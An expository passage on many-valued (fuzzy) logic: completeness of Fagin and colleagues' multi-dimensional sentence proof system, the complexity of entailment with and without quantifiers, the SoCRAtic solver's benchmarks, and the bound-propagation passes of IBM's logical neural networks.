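In Gödel logic, the degree of "A or B" is the larger of the degrees of A and B, so if "A or B" is 0.5, neither A nor B can exceed 0.5. These two limits are too weak, because they also allow both degrees to be 0.3, which would make "A or B" 0.3. We can express the full constraint by combining statements about A alone with statements about B alone: either A is 0.5 and B is at most 0.5, or B is 0.5 and A is at most 0.5.

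Fagin and colleagues proved in the 2020 version of their paper that no such repair exists in Łukasiewicz logic. Their argument can be pictured using a square in which each point is an assignment, with the degree of A on the horizontal axis and the degree of B on the vertical axis. A statement about A combined with a statement about B selects a rectangle, possibly with gaps. Any finite combination using "and", "or" and "not" selects finitely many of these rectangles.

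In Łukasiewicz logic, the assignments that give "A or B" the degree 0.5 form a sloping line, on which the degrees of A and B add up to 0.5. A rectangle that lies entirely on this line must be a single point. If it contained two different degrees for A, say 0.1 and 0.2, it would combine both with the same degree for B, and the two sums could not both be 0.5. Finitely many rectangles therefore cannot cover the line. The same is true in product logic, where the assignments lie on the curve x+y−xy = 0.5, with x and y the degrees of A and B, because this curve is nowhere parallel to an axis. In Gödel logic, the assignments form two straight edges parallel to the axes, and each edge counts as a rectangle.

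A multi-dimensional sentence, or MD-sentence, avoids the problem by describing several formulas jointly. It has the form

⟨σ₁, …, σₖ; S⟩,

where σ₁ to σₖ are formulas and S, the information set, is a set of k-tuples of truth degrees. An assignment satisfies the MD-sentence if the degrees it gives to σ₁, …, σₖ, taken in that order, form one of the tuples in S. What we learn about A and B from the example is exactly ⟨A, B; S⟩, where S contains every pair of degrees that add up to 0.5.

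An assignment either satisfies an MD-sentence or doesn't, even though the formulas inside the sentence have degrees of truth. "Not" can therefore apply to the whole MD-sentence or to a formula inside it. The negation of ⟨A; {0.3}⟩ means that A has some degree other than 0.3. Negating only the formula gives ⟨not A; {0.3}⟩, which means that "not A" has degree 0.3 and so, in Łukasiewicz logic, that A has degree 0.7.

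### The axiom and the rules

The proof system has a single axiom, ⟨σ₁, …, σₖ; [0, 1]ᵏ⟩, which holds for any formulas. It means only that every formula has a degree between 0 and 1. All other deductions come from six rules. The examples in the table use Łukasiewicz logic.

| Rule | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder | List the formulas in a different order and rearrange each tuple to match | ⟨A, B; {(0.2, 0.3)}⟩ gives ⟨B, A; {(0.3, 0.2)}⟩ |
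| Extend | Add formulas and allow them every degree | ⟨A; {0.2}⟩ gives ⟨A, B; {0.2} × [0, 1]⟩ |
| Intersect | Merge two MD-sentences about the same formulas, keeping the tuples that both allow | ⟨A; [0, 0.5]⟩ and ⟨A; [0.3, 1]⟩ give ⟨A; [0.3, 0.5]⟩ |
| Project | Drop formulas, along with their places in each tuple | ⟨A, B; {(0.2, 0.3)}⟩ gives ⟨A; {0.2}⟩ |
| Weaken | Enlarge the information set | ⟨A; {0.2}⟩ gives ⟨A; [0, 0.5]⟩ |
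| Enforce | Delete every tuple that disobeys the connectives | ⟨A, not A; [0, 1]²⟩ gives ⟨A, not A; S⟩, where S contains the pairs (a, 1−a) |

Only the enforce rule depends on the logic. Badia and colleagues call a tuple "good" if it satisfies the connectives, and one can test each tuple separately. For the formulas A, B and "A and B", the tuple (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) is good in product logic because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It isn't good in Łukasiewicz logic, because strong conjunction gives max(0, 0.5 + 0.4 − 1) = 0.

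Contradictory premises prove every MD-sentence, just as they prove everything in two-valued logic. For example, ⟨A; {0.2}⟩ and ⟨A; {0.3}⟩ give ⟨A; ∅⟩, whose information set is empty. One can then extend this sentence to include any other formulas, project A away, and enlarge the empty set to any information set.

Suppose a network gives A the degree of truth 0.9 and B the degree 0.7, and an engineer gives "if A then B" the degree 0.95. In Łukasiewicz logic, A and the rule together require B to be exactly 0.85, which contradicts the network's 0.7. If all three numbers enter as exact premises, the system can therefore prove anything. Entering ranges of degrees instead makes such contradictions less common but can't prevent them.

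### Deriving B from A and "if A then B"

Suppose A has a truth degree of at least 0.8 and "if A then B" has a truth degree of at least 0.9. As MD-sentences, these premises are ⟨A; [0.8, 1]⟩ and ⟨if A then B; [0.9, 1]⟩. The derivation in Łukasiewicz logic is as follows.

1. Extend both premises to the formulas A, B and "if A then B", and put these in the same order. The information sets are now [0.8, 1] × [0, 1] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, 1] × [0.9, 1].
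2. Intersect them, which gives [0.8, 1] × [0, 1] × [0.9, 1]. Nothing restricts B yet. The triple (0.8, 0, 0.9), for instance, is still allowed.
3. Enforce the connectives. A triple (a, b, c) survives only if c = min(1, 1−a+b). The triple (0.8, 0, 0.9) disappears, because these degrees for A and B would give the rule only 0.2. Since c is at least 0.9, every surviving triple has b ≥ a−0.1, and since a is at least 0.8, b is at least 0.7.
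4. Reorder and project onto B. Every degree from 0.7 to 1 occurs in some surviving triple, so the result is ⟨B; [0.7, 1]⟩.

In another logic, only the calculation in step 3 changes.

| Logic | When "if A then B" is at least 0.9 | What follows about B |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | b ≥ a−0.1 | at least 0.7 |
| Product | b ≥ 0.9a | at least 0.72 |
| Gödel | b ≥ a or b ≥ 0.9 | at least 0.8 |

Each lower bound equals the strong conjunction of 0.8 and 0.9 in that logic, as graded modus ponens would give. But the MD-system can keep information that graded modus ponens loses. If we project onto the pair A and B in step 4 rather than onto B alone, the Łukasiewicz result is that A is at least 0.8 and B is no more than 0.1 below A. If we later learn that A is fully true, we can conclude that B is at least 0.9. From the separate bounds "A is at least 0.8" and "B is at least 0.7", we could still conclude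 only that B is at least 0.7.

Upper limits work the same way. *Tight inference and real-valued logic* (Badia, Fagin and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule "if A then B" with a degree between 0.7 and 0.8, where A has a degree between 0.4 and 0.5. In Łukasiewicz logic, B must then lie between 0.1 and 0.3. B has an upper limit only because the rule is known to be partly false. If the rule could be fully true, B could have any degree up to 1.

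### Why the rules miss nothing

Soundness is easy to check one rule at a time. If an assignment satisfies an MD-sentence, the tuple of degrees it produces is in the information set. That tuple is always consistent with the connectives, so the enforce rule never deletes it, and none of the other rules can remove it either.

Completeness takes more work. Suppose that finitely many premises entail an MD-sentence γ. Fagin and colleagues show how to build a proof of γ.

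1. List every formula that appears in the premises or in γ, together with all the parts of those formulas, down to the atomic statements. The list is finite.
2. Extend each premise to the whole list.
3. Enforce the connectives on each extended premise.
4. Put the formulas in the same order everywhere, and intersect all the information sets to get a single set T.
5. Project T onto the formulas in γ.
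6. Weaken the result to γ.

The last step is allowed only if every tuple left after the projection is also in γ's information set. To show this, Fagin and colleagues use a property they call "minimized". An MD-sentence is minimized if every tuple in its information set comes from an assignment that satisfies the sentence.

Step 3 produces minimized MD-sentences because each tuple comes from an assignment. The tuple covers the whole list of formulas, so it includes a degree for every atomic statement, and those degrees define an assignment. Since the tuple also obeys the connectives, working upwards from the atomic statements shows that the assignment gives each longer formula exactly the degree listed in the tuple. Intersection preserves this property, so every tuple in T comes from an assignment that satisfies all the premises.

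Any tuple left after the projection in step 5 is part of a longer tuple in T, which comes from an assignment that satisfies all the premises. Since the premises entail γ, this assignment also satisfies γ. The tuple is therefore in γ's information set, and step 6 is legitimate.

The proof works only because the list in step 1 includes the parts of every formula. Suppose the list contained A and "if A then B" but not B. In Łukasiewicz logic, A cannot have degree 0.5 while "if A then B" has degree 0.1, because B would need degree −0.4. Without B on the list, the enforce rule would not apply, so this impossible pair would remain.

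The same construction shows that any Boolean combination of MD-sentences, using "and", "or" and "not", is equivalent to a single MD-sentence. Once two MD-sentences range over the same list of formulas and obey the connectives, "and" takes the intersection of their information sets, "or" takes the union, and "not" takes the complement. For example, "A is at least 0.8 or B is at most 0.3" is one MD-sentence about A and B. Because the negation of an MD-sentence is also equivalent to an MD-sentence, entailment reduces to satisfiability, with premises entailing γ exactly when no assignment satisfies both the premises and the negation of γ. Fagin and colleagues' decision procedure tests for this in Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic.

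### Why the premises must be finite in number

The completeness theorem fails for infinite sets of premises. The earlier example from Łukasiewicz logic, with its infinite list of premises about repeated copies of A, is also a counterexample here, because all its premises are easy to write as MD-sentences.

MD-sentences also allow a simpler example that uses no connectives. The premises ⟨A; [0, 1/2]⟩, ⟨A; [0, 1/3]⟩, ⟨A; [0, 1/4]⟩ and so on entail ⟨A; {0}⟩. But a proof can use only finitely many of them, and if the strongest it uses is ⟨A; [0, 1/100]⟩, A could still be 0.01. Since no connective is involved, the same failure occurs in Gödel and product logic. Pavelka's theorem avoids it because his proofs need only approach the right degree.

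The theorem covers a knowledge base with finitely many facts and rules about named objects. A rule about infinitely many objects amounts to infinitely many such premises, and quantified rules require the separate first-order theorem of Badia and colleagues.

### Adding weights

In some neuro-symbolic systems, including logical neural networks, each input to a connective has a weight that reflects its importance. With weights w₁ and w₂, Fagin and colleagues give the strong conjunction of Łukasiewicz logic the value

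max(0, 1 − w₁(1−a) − w₂(1−b)).

Each weight multiplies its input's shortfall from full truth. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.6, the unweighted strong conjunction is 0.5. Halving the weight of B reduces its shortfall from 0.4 to 0.2, which raises the result to 0.7.

Fagin and colleagues cover weighted formulas by changing only the enforce rule, which now tests each tuple against the weighted functions. The proofs of completeness and of closure under Boolean combinations then work as before. They consider the ease of this extension an advantage of their approach.

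The proof requires only that the connectives be functions that compute a formula's degree from the degrees of its parts. Badia and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore covers even logics in which "A and B" can differ from "B and A". The published paper also treats truth values that are probabilities, which need extra steps because the probability of "A and B" does not depend only on the probabilities of A and of B.

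The theorem guarantees that the system derives everything that follows from a given set of functions, whether or not those functions make sense as "and" or "if-then". Suppose both weights in the formula above are 0.3. If A and B are both completely false, "A and B" still has degree 0.4. The proof system is sound and complete for this connective too, so it will correctly derive conclusions that would be unacceptable for an ordinary "and". If training sets the weights, someone has to check separately that the trained connectives still behave like the logical operations they are named after.

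### Is this still a proof system?

In a conventional calculus, one can check a proof without knowing what the symbols mean. To apply modus ponens, a program only has to recognise that one line is A and another is "if A then B". The enforce rule, by contrast, uses the truth functions directly. One could object that it just restates the semantics as a rule of inference, so completeness is hardly surprising.

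The length of the proofs supports this objection. With n premises, the construction above needs at most 4n+2 applications of the rules, however complicated the formulas are. In ordinary calculi, difficult conclusions can require very long proofs. Here the difficulty is within the steps, especially in working out which tuples survive the enforce rule. Fagin and colleagues show that even deciding whether any tuple survives is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

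Most information sets have no finite description, because the interval from 0 to 1 has uncountably many subsets. Even a set with a short description can be impossible to compute with. Let S be the set of all numbers 1/n for which the n-th computer program eventually stops. Weakening ⟨A; {1/n}⟩ to ⟨A; S⟩ is then a correct step exactly when the n-th program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So no algorithm can check every proof in the full system.

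Earlier systems also built semantics into their rules. J. A. Goguen, whose work inspired Pavelka, wrote that a logic of inexact concepts "does not have a purely syntactic form", as Haniková recalls. The bookkeeping axioms of rational Pavelka logic record results of Łukasiewicz arithmetic. Still, each of these axioms is a finite string of symbols that a program can verify, so a program can check any proof in that logic, but not every proof in the full MD-system.

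In return, Fagin and colleagues offer a single system for all these logics. One can move from Łukasiewicz to product logic by replacing the functions in the enforce rule, and the completeness theorem still holds. Conventional calculi require new axioms and a new proof for each logic, and these can be hard to find. Łukasiewicz conjectured that a short list of axioms was complete for his logic, and Alan Rose and J. Barkley Rosser later published a proof. Adding truth constants creates different difficulties in different logics. In product logic, Haniková notes, the bookkeeping axioms remain true even if every constant except 0 is read as 1, so they don't determine what "0.5" means. In Łukasiewicz logic, the strong conjunction of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0, which rules out this reading.

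This flexibility is very useful to engineers who want to compare connectives or learn them from data. They can avoid the worst problems by restricting the information sets, for example to those defined by finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients. The connectives of Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic are piecewise linear, so applying the rules never requires a set outside this class. A program can therefore check every step, though the checking may take a very long time.

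## How hard is it to compute what follows, with and without quantifiers?

A completeness theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but a system still has to find it. Fagin and colleagues therefore wrote SoCRAtic, a program that decides whether premises entail a conclusion by searching for a counterexample. It handles Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic without quantifiers. In the worst case it takes exponential time, as all known methods do even for two-valued logic. With quantifiers, no program can decide entailment in general unless one fixes a finite list of objects in advance.

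### Splitting the problem into linear cases

SoCRAtic uses linear programming, a standard method that either finds numbers satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exist. To apply it to MD-sentences, Fagin and colleagues require the set of allowed degrees for each formula to be a finite union of intervals with rational endpoints, such as [0, 0.2] ∪ [0.8, 1].

An MD-sentence can then no longer list arbitrary combinations of degrees, but formulas can still express many of them, as with the earlier premise that "A or B" has degree 0.5. Formulas cannot express the premise that B is the square of A, because every formula in these two logics computes a piecewise linear function.

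The procedure has five steps.

1. List every formula in the premises and the query, along with all its parts, and introduce a variable for the degree of each.
2. Add the negation of the query to the premises, so that any solution is a counterexample.
3. Choose one of the allowed intervals for each formula.
4. Choose one linear case for each connective.
5. Test the resulting system by linear programming, and repeat for all other choices. The premises entail the query exactly when no system has a solution.

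The earlier premises are that A is at least 0.8 and "if A then B" is at least 0.9, and the query is that B is at least 0.7. Let a, b and c be the degrees of A, B and "if A then B". The negated query is b < 0.7. In Łukasiewicz logic, c = min(1, 1−a+b), which is piecewise linear with two cases.

- If a ≤ b, then c = 1. Since a is at least 0.8, so is b, which contradicts b < 0.7.
- If a > b, then c = 1−a+b. Since c is at least 0.9, b is at least a−0.1 and therefore at least 0.7, which is again a contradiction.

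Neither case has a solution, so the premises entail the query. If the query is instead that B is at least 0.75, the second case has the solution a = 0.8, b = 0.7 and c = 0.9. Anyone can check that these degrees satisfy the premises and violate the query.

For Gödel logic, only the second case changes, to c = b. Product logic doesn't fit this scheme because its second case is c = b/a, which becomes ca = b and multiplies two unknowns. Entailment in product logic is still decidable, but it requires methods for polynomial inequalities, which are generally much slower.

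### How the number of cases grows

Suppose there are P premises, each formula has at most N allowed intervals, and the list in step 1 contains M formulas. For a query about a single formula, Fagin and colleagues show that the procedure needs at most

(PN + N + 1)ᴹ · 2ᴹ

linear programs. The first factor counts the choices of intervals, and the second counts the choices of cases for the connectives. In the example P is 2, N is 1 and M is 3, so the bound is 4³ × 2³ = 512, although two linear programs were enough.

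If M is fixed, the bound is polynomial in P and N. Each linear program takes polynomial time to solve, so the whole procedure does too. This result has limited use because a fixed M means extra premises can only restrict the same formulas further. M grows whenever a knowledge base gains a fact about something new, and each new formula multiplies the bound by 2(PN + N + 1), which is 204 for a hundred premises with one interval each.

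### The same worst case as two-valued logic

Fagin and colleagues use 3SAT, a standard hard problem in two-valued logic, to prove that some exponential growth is probably unavoidable. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three atomic statements or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

A 3SAT problem can be turned into premises that restrict every atomic statement to degree 0 or 1 and every clause to degree 1. With only 0 and 1 available, the connectives behave as in two-valued logic, so an assignment satisfies the premises exactly when it solves the 3SAT problem. If the query is the contradiction that A and "not A" both have degree 1, the premises entail it exactly when the 3SAT problem has no solution. A fast test for entailment would therefore also be a fast test for unsolvable 3SAT problems, so entailment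 is co-NP-hard.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check quickly. For entailment, a "no" means that a counterexample exists. The certificate lists the right interval for each formula and the right case for each connective, and one linear program can then confirm that there is a counterexample. Entailment from such premises is therefore in co-NP. Since it is also co-NP-hard, it is co-NP-complete, like entailment in two-valued logic.

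For Łukasiewicz logic, this agrees with an older result. In *Satisfiability in many-valued sentential logic is NP-complete* (1987), Daniele Mundici proved that deciding whether some assignment makes a given formula fully true is NP-complete, as it is in two-valued logic, even though each atomic statement has infinitely many possible degrees. As Haniková explains in *Computing the validity degree in Łukasiewicz logic*, a formula divides the space of assignments into regions, and its degree is a linear function within each region, so its lowest and highest degrees occur at corners of these regions.

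If a formula contains n atomic statements that occur m times in total, the coordinates of every corner are fractions with denominators of at most (m/n)ⁿ. For "A or not A" with the weak "or", n is 1 and m is 2, so it is enough to try A = 0, 1/2 and 1. The lowest degree of truth is 0.5, at A = 1/2. With 20 atomic statements that occur three times each, the denominators can reach 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. That is far too many corners to try, but each coordinate's denominator has at most ten digits, so a counterexample is still easy to write down and check.

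Haniková and Jankovec (2026), in *Satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic and its unbounded relative*, extend this result to a logic whose degrees can be any real number. In that logic, degrees of 0 or more count as true and degrees of −1 or less as false. They first show that any solvable problem has a solution whose numbers are not too large. They then shrink these numbers into a narrow band around 1/2, where the Łukasiewicz connectives can simulate ordinary addition without hitting the limits at 0 and 1. This translation takes polynomial time, so satisfiability in the unbounded logic is NP-complete too.

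Intermediate degrees can still make special cases harder. In *The Complexity of 3-Valued Łukasiewicz Rules*, Bofill, Manyà and colleagues studied a restricted class of formulas whose satisfiability takes linear time to decide when there are only two truth values. They proved that adding a third truth value makes the problem NP-complete. The three-valued problem is polynomial if the then-part of each rule has at most one element.

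Users often want to know which degrees a conclusion can have, not just whether it meets a particular bound. Badia and colleagues' work on tight inference in Łukasiewicz logic shows that deciding whether a given rational degree is possible is NP-complete. Listing all the possible degrees can be harder, because they may form exponentially many separate intervals. Suppose the premises place x₀ in [0.2, 0.4] or [0.6, 0.8], and also require x₀ to equal either "x₁ or x₁" or "not x₁ or not x₁", with the strong "or". Since the strong "or" doubles a degree of up to 0.5, x₁ must lie in one of four intervals: [0.1, 0.2], [0.3, 0.4], [0.6, 0.7] or [0.8, 0.9]. Each further step doubles the number of intervals, so after 20 steps there are more than two million. A system that reports only the lowest and highest possible degrees avoids listing the intervals, but doesn't show which degrees in between are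 impossible.

### Running the procedure on a computer

The 2022 version of Fagin and colleagues' paper describes an implementation of SoCRAtic that uses mixed-integer programming instead of solving a separate linear program for every combination of cases. Some of the variables can only be 0 or 1, and these act as switches. For z = min(x, y), for example, one constraint is z ≥ x − (1−s). If the switch s is 1, this means z ≥ x, and if s is 0, it is always true. This and similar constraints force z = x when s = 1 and z = y when s = 0. IBM's commercial solver CPLEX then searches for suitable switches and degrees together, and can often discard many combinations at once.

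Linear programming only allows ≤ and ≥, so the program replaces a strict inequality such as b < 0.7 with b ≤ 0.7 − δ and makes δ as large as possible. It accepts the counterexample only if δ is above 10⁻⁸, since rounding errors can make δ slightly positive when its true value is 0.

Because of this tolerance, the program can be unsound even though the procedure is exact. Suppose the only premise is that A is at least 0.699999999 and the query is that A is at least 0.7. The premise doesn't entail the query, but every counterexample falls short of 0.7 by at most 10⁻⁹, so the program rejects them all and reports an entailment. This error will rarely matter for the output of a neural network, which is usually accurate to far fewer digits. Very narrow intervals are more dangerous. If a premise requires A to be above 0 but at most 10⁻⁹, the program treats it as a contradiction and reports that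 the premise entails every query. Exact arithmetic with fractions would prevent both errors but would usually be slower.

Fagin and colleagues tested the program on a laptop. They first gave it 82 axioms and tautologies (formulas that are always fully true) from Hájek's 1998 monograph. 65 hold in both Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic, 12 only in Łukasiewicz logic and 5 only in Gödel logic. The program confirmed every formula in the logics where it should hold, and the formulas specific to one logic failed in the other, as expected. Running the full set in both logics took 2.9 seconds.

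A harder test used k atomic statements and 2ᵏ clauses, one for each choice of which statements to negate. Each clause excludes one two-valued assignment, so together they exclude them all, but removing any one clause makes the problem satisfiable. The answers are the same in Gödel logic, even when the statements can take any degree. In Łukasiewicz logic, giving every statement degree 0.5 would satisfy all the clauses, so Fagin and colleagues required each degree to be below 1/k or above 1−1/k. The table gives the run times in seconds.

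| k | Clauses | Gödel, all clauses | Gödel, one clause dropped | Łukasiewicz, all clauses | Łukasiewicz, one clause dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.46 | 1.99 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 33.3 | 10.9 | 5.06 | 5.01 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 119 | 25.8 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 696 | 71.0 | 38.0 | 35.6 |

Some of this growth is inevitable, because the number of clauses doubles at each step. But between k = 13 and k = 14, the time for the full set of clauses rose almost sixfold in Gödel logic and threefold in Łukasiewicz logic. Fagin and colleagues think Gödel logic is slower because it takes minimums and maximums of many degrees, while Łukasiewicz logic mostly adds degrees and cuts off the result at 0 or 1. They call the algorithm a "baseline approach", which seems fair, since it needed more than eleven minutes for a problem with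 14 atomic statements.

Another test concerned proof by cases, which infers B from "A implies B" and "not A implies B". Written as a single formula, this is a tautology in two-valued logic but not in Łukasiewicz or Gödel logic. When A and B can take any degree, the formula's degree is always at least 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic but has no positive lower bound in Gödel logic. For example, if A and B both have degree 0.01, the formula also has degree 0.01 in Gödel logic. The program found that the formula is fully true in both logics if either A or B is restricted to 0 or 1.

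Fagin and colleagues then stress-tested the program on the same formula, with about 10,000 intervals for each of A, B and the query. Trying every combination would have meant checking about a trillion cases, but the program finished in 11.8 seconds for Gödel logic and 9.4 seconds for Łukasiewicz logic.

### Why quantifiers put entailment out of reach

A formula with quantifiers, such as "everyone smokes", depends on a domain, the set of objects that "everyone" covers. Such a formula is valid if it is fully true for every domain, finite or infinite, and every choice of degrees.

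In two-valued logic with quantifiers, a program can confirm any valid formula by generating proofs one after another until it finds a proof of that formula, but it may run forever on a formula that isn't valid. The set of valid formulas is recursively enumerable, which means that a program can list its members.

In 1962, Bruno Scarpellini proved that the valid formulas of first-order Łukasiewicz logic (the version with quantifiers) are not recursively enumerable. Therefore, no sound proof system whose proofs a program can check derives them all. Haniková and Jankovec also cite a more exact result by Matthias Ragaz, that the set of valid formulas is Π₂-complete. Problems in the class Π₂ have the form "for every n there is an m such that", followed by a condition that a program can check. Deciding validity in first-order Łukasiewicz logic is exactly as hard as deciding whether a given program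 stops on every input, which is a typical Π₂ problem. Even someone who could always tell whether a program stops on one given input would have no general method for deciding validity.

Novák's extension of Pavelka's theorem shows where this form comes from. In Łukasiewicz logic, a formula is valid exactly when, for every degree below 1, there is a proof that the formula has at least that degree. A program can find any one of these proofs by searching, but it would have to find infinitely many to establish validity this way, because a proof for 0.99 doesn't guarantee one for 0.999.

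Badia and colleagues point out that the valid formulas of first-order product logic are not recursively enumerable either, but that first-order Gödel logic has an ordinary proof system. Gödel logic was slower than Łukasiewicz logic in the clause tests, but it is easier to handle with quantifiers.

### MD-sentences with quantifiers

Badia and colleagues nevertheless extended the completeness theorem for MD-sentences to formulas with quantifiers. They start with a fixed domain. A formula with a free variable, such as "x smokes", has a separate degree for each object, so its entry in a tuple is a function from objects to degrees instead of a single number.

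Suppose the domain consists of Ann and Bob, and an MD-sentence lists the formulas "x smokes" and "everyone smokes". One possible tuple consists of the function that gives Ann 0.9 and Bob 0.6, followed by the number 0.6. The enforce rule keeps this tuple because 0.6 is the lower of Ann's and Bob's degrees. If the last entry were 0.7, the rule would delete the tuple. An infinite domain works the same way, with the infimum in place of the minimum.

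The other rules hardly change. The completeness proof follows the same steps as before and still requires a finite number of premises. Badia and colleagues show that considering one domain of each finite size and one countably infinite domain is enough to cover all domains. Their theorem then applies to every finite set of MD-sentences whose formulas have no free variables.

The method also works for modal logic, which adds "necessarily" and "possibly". A statement has a degree in each of several possible worlds, and a relation determines which worlds are accessible from which. The degree of "necessarily A" in a world is the infimum of A's degrees in the worlds accessible from it, and the degree of "possibly A" is their supremum. If A has degrees 0.9 and 0.6 in the two accessible worlds, "necessarily A" has degree 0.6 and "possibly A" has degree 0.9. Badia and colleagues prove completeness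 for any fixed set of worlds and fixed relation, but leave open whether their theorem extends to classes of these structures.

A complete system for first-order Łukasiewicz logic is compatible with Scarpellini's theorem because no program can check all the system's proofs. With an infinite domain, applying the enforce rule can require finding the infimum of infinitely many unrelated degrees. Badia and colleagues prove that no program can even list all the cases in which some tuple survives the rule. Each proof has finitely many lines, but the information sets on those lines can contain infinite detail.

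They therefore compare their system with infinitary proof systems, which have rules with infinitely many premises. Louise Hay's work of 1963 led to such a rule for first-order Łukasiewicz logic. The rule allows one to infer A after proving "A or Aⁿ" for every positive integer n, where Aⁿ is the strong conjunction of n copies of A and "or" is also strong. Each formula is fully true exactly when the truth value of A is at least n/(n+1), so together they force that value to be 1. But nobody can write out the infinitely many proofs that the rule requires.

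In *Strong completeness for the predicate logic of the continuous t-norms*, Castaño, Díaz Varela and Savoy (2024) used another infinitary rule to axiomatise what follows in every logic with a continuous t-norm. Unlike the theorem for MD-sentences, theirs allows infinitely many premises, but it only covers inferences from fully true premises to fully true conclusions. Badia and colleagues concede that their own system is "less 'usable' in practice than a finitary one", but argue that it is no less usable than an infinitary system.

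### Fixing the objects in advance

Many knowledge bases concern a finite list of objects, such as the customers of a bank. According to Badia and colleagues, the published applications of logical neural networks need only finite lists. Over such a list, "everyone smokes" is the weak conjunction of its instances, and "someone smokes" is their weak disjunction. Writing out the instances, which logicians call grounding, removes the quantifiers. A procedure like SoCRAtic can then decide entailment in Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic for information sets made of rational intervals.

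Computing what follows from formulas with quantifiers requires knowing how many objects the domain contains, not just that it is finite. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that the formulas of two-valued first-order logic that are valid in all finite domains are not recursively enumerable, and later work extended his theorem to a large class of many-valued logics.

A fixed list also changes which conclusions follow. If Ann and Bob are the only people, and "smokes" is at least 0.9 for Ann and at least 0.8 for Bob, then "everyone smokes" is at least 0.8. If someone adds Cara to the list without saying whether she smokes, this conclusion no longer follows, because her degree could be 0. A system that reasons over a fixed list has to recheck its universal conclusions whenever the list grows.

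Grounding makes inference harder to compute mainly because it creates many instances. A rule with v variables has nᵛ instances over n objects. For example, the rule "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" has n³ instances. Each instance adds two compound formulas to the list in step 1 of SoCRAtic's procedure, one for the if-part and one for the whole instance.

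| Objects | Atomic statements about parents and grandparents | Instances of the rule | Compound formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 1 billion | 2 billion |

For 1,000 objects, storing one 8-byte number per compound formula takes 16 gigabytes. Each of these formulas has two linear cases, so the bound on the number of linear programs is above 2^(2 billion), a number with about 600 million digits. A good solver would avoid most of these cases, but it would still have to read a problem with billions of constraints.

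Engineers can often avoid writing out instances that make no difference. If the records list at most two parents for each of the 1,000 people, and every other "parent" statement has degree 0, at most 4,000 instances have an if-part above 0. The rest are automatically fully true.

This shortcut assumes that the records are complete. If the degrees of the unrecorded pairs are unknown, any of the billion instances might matter. If a neural network supplies the degrees and gives every unrecorded pair 0.01, whether the system can still skip instances depends on the logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, the strong conjunction of 0.01 and 0.01 is 0, so the if-part is still completely false for two unrecorded pairs. In Gödel logic, the conjunction is 0.01, so the system can't discard the instance. It can't rely on a random sample of the instances either, because one completely false instance among the billion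 gives the whole rule degree 0.

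## Does a logical neural network draw all the right conclusions and no wrong ones?

A logical neural network keeps a lower and an upper bound on the truth degree of every statement and tightens these bounds step by step. Each step involves only one connective and its parts, so it takes far less computation than the exhaustive search of a program like SoCRAtic. If the steps match the connectives, the network never rules out a degree that the premises allow, but it misses some conclusions that follow from them, including very simple ones.

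An IBM team introduced the design in *Logical Neural Networks*. Riegel (2021), in *Neural=Symbolic*, traces the idea to the first artificial neuron, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 as a model of a logic gate. Their neuron can compute "p and q" by adding two inputs, each 0 or 1, and firing if the sum is above 1.5. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes "p or q". Later neurons had adjustable weights and graded outputs, which made them easier to train but broke the link with logic that IBM's design tries to restore.

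### One neuron for each connective

The network has one neuron for each atomic statement and one for each connective in each formula. For "if it rained and it is cold, the road is icy", it needs three neurons for the atomic statements, one for "and", and one for "if-then". Other formulas that mention rain use the same "rain" neuron, which is how information passes between formulas.

Logical neural networks mainly use a weighted form of Łukasiewicz logic. Each connective has weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias β, and its neuron cuts off any result below 0 or above 1.

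| Connective | Value before the cut-off |
|---|---|
| a and b | β − w₁(1−a) − w₂(1−b) |
| a or b | 1 − β + w₁a + w₂b |
| if a then b | 1 − β + w₁(1−a) + w₂b |

When the weights and the bias are all 1, these are the ordinary Łukasiewicz connectives. The bias β controls how hard a formula is to satisfy, and changing it can turn one connective into another. For a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, "and" has the value 0 if β is 1 but 0.7 if β is 2, which is the value "or" normally gives. Training therefore has to limit the bias as well as the weights.

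### Truth bounds and the four states

Bounds let the network distinguish a half-true statement, with bounds of 0.5 and 0.5, from one it has no information about, with bounds of 0 and 1. A threshold α, above ½ and at most 1, sorts the bounds into four main states. The examples use α = 0.9.

| State | Condition | Example of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| True | Both bounds are at least α | 0.92 to 1 |
| False | Both bounds are at most 1−α | 0 to 0.06 |
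| Unknown | The lower bound is at most 1−α and the upper bound at least α | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| Contradictory | The lower bound is above the upper bound | Lower 0.7, upper 0.55 |

Bounds such as 0.65 to 0.75 fit none of these states, so the team adds weaker labels, in this case "more true than not".

### The upward and downward passes

An upward pass computes bounds for each formula from the bounds of its parts. A downward pass goes the other way and uses the bounds of a formula to tighten those of its parts. For "if x then y" with ordinary connectives, a downward pass makes two main calculations:

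- y is at least (lower bound of x) + (lower bound of the rule) − 1, which is graded modus ponens.
- x is at most 1 − (lower bound of the rule) + (upper bound of y), which is its mirror image, modus tollens.

If a new bound is tighter than the old one, the network keeps it. Otherwise the old bound stays.

Suppose "it rained" has a degree of at least 0.8 and a grip sensor limits "the road is slippery" to at most 0.75. The rule "if it rained, the road is wet" has a degree of at least 0.9, and "if the road is wet, it is slippery" has a degree of at least 0.95. The first upward pass yields only the bounds 0 to 1 for each rule, which are looser than its existing bounds, so the tightening comes from the downward passes.

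| Step | It rained | The road is wet | The road is slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Round 1, rain rule | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 |
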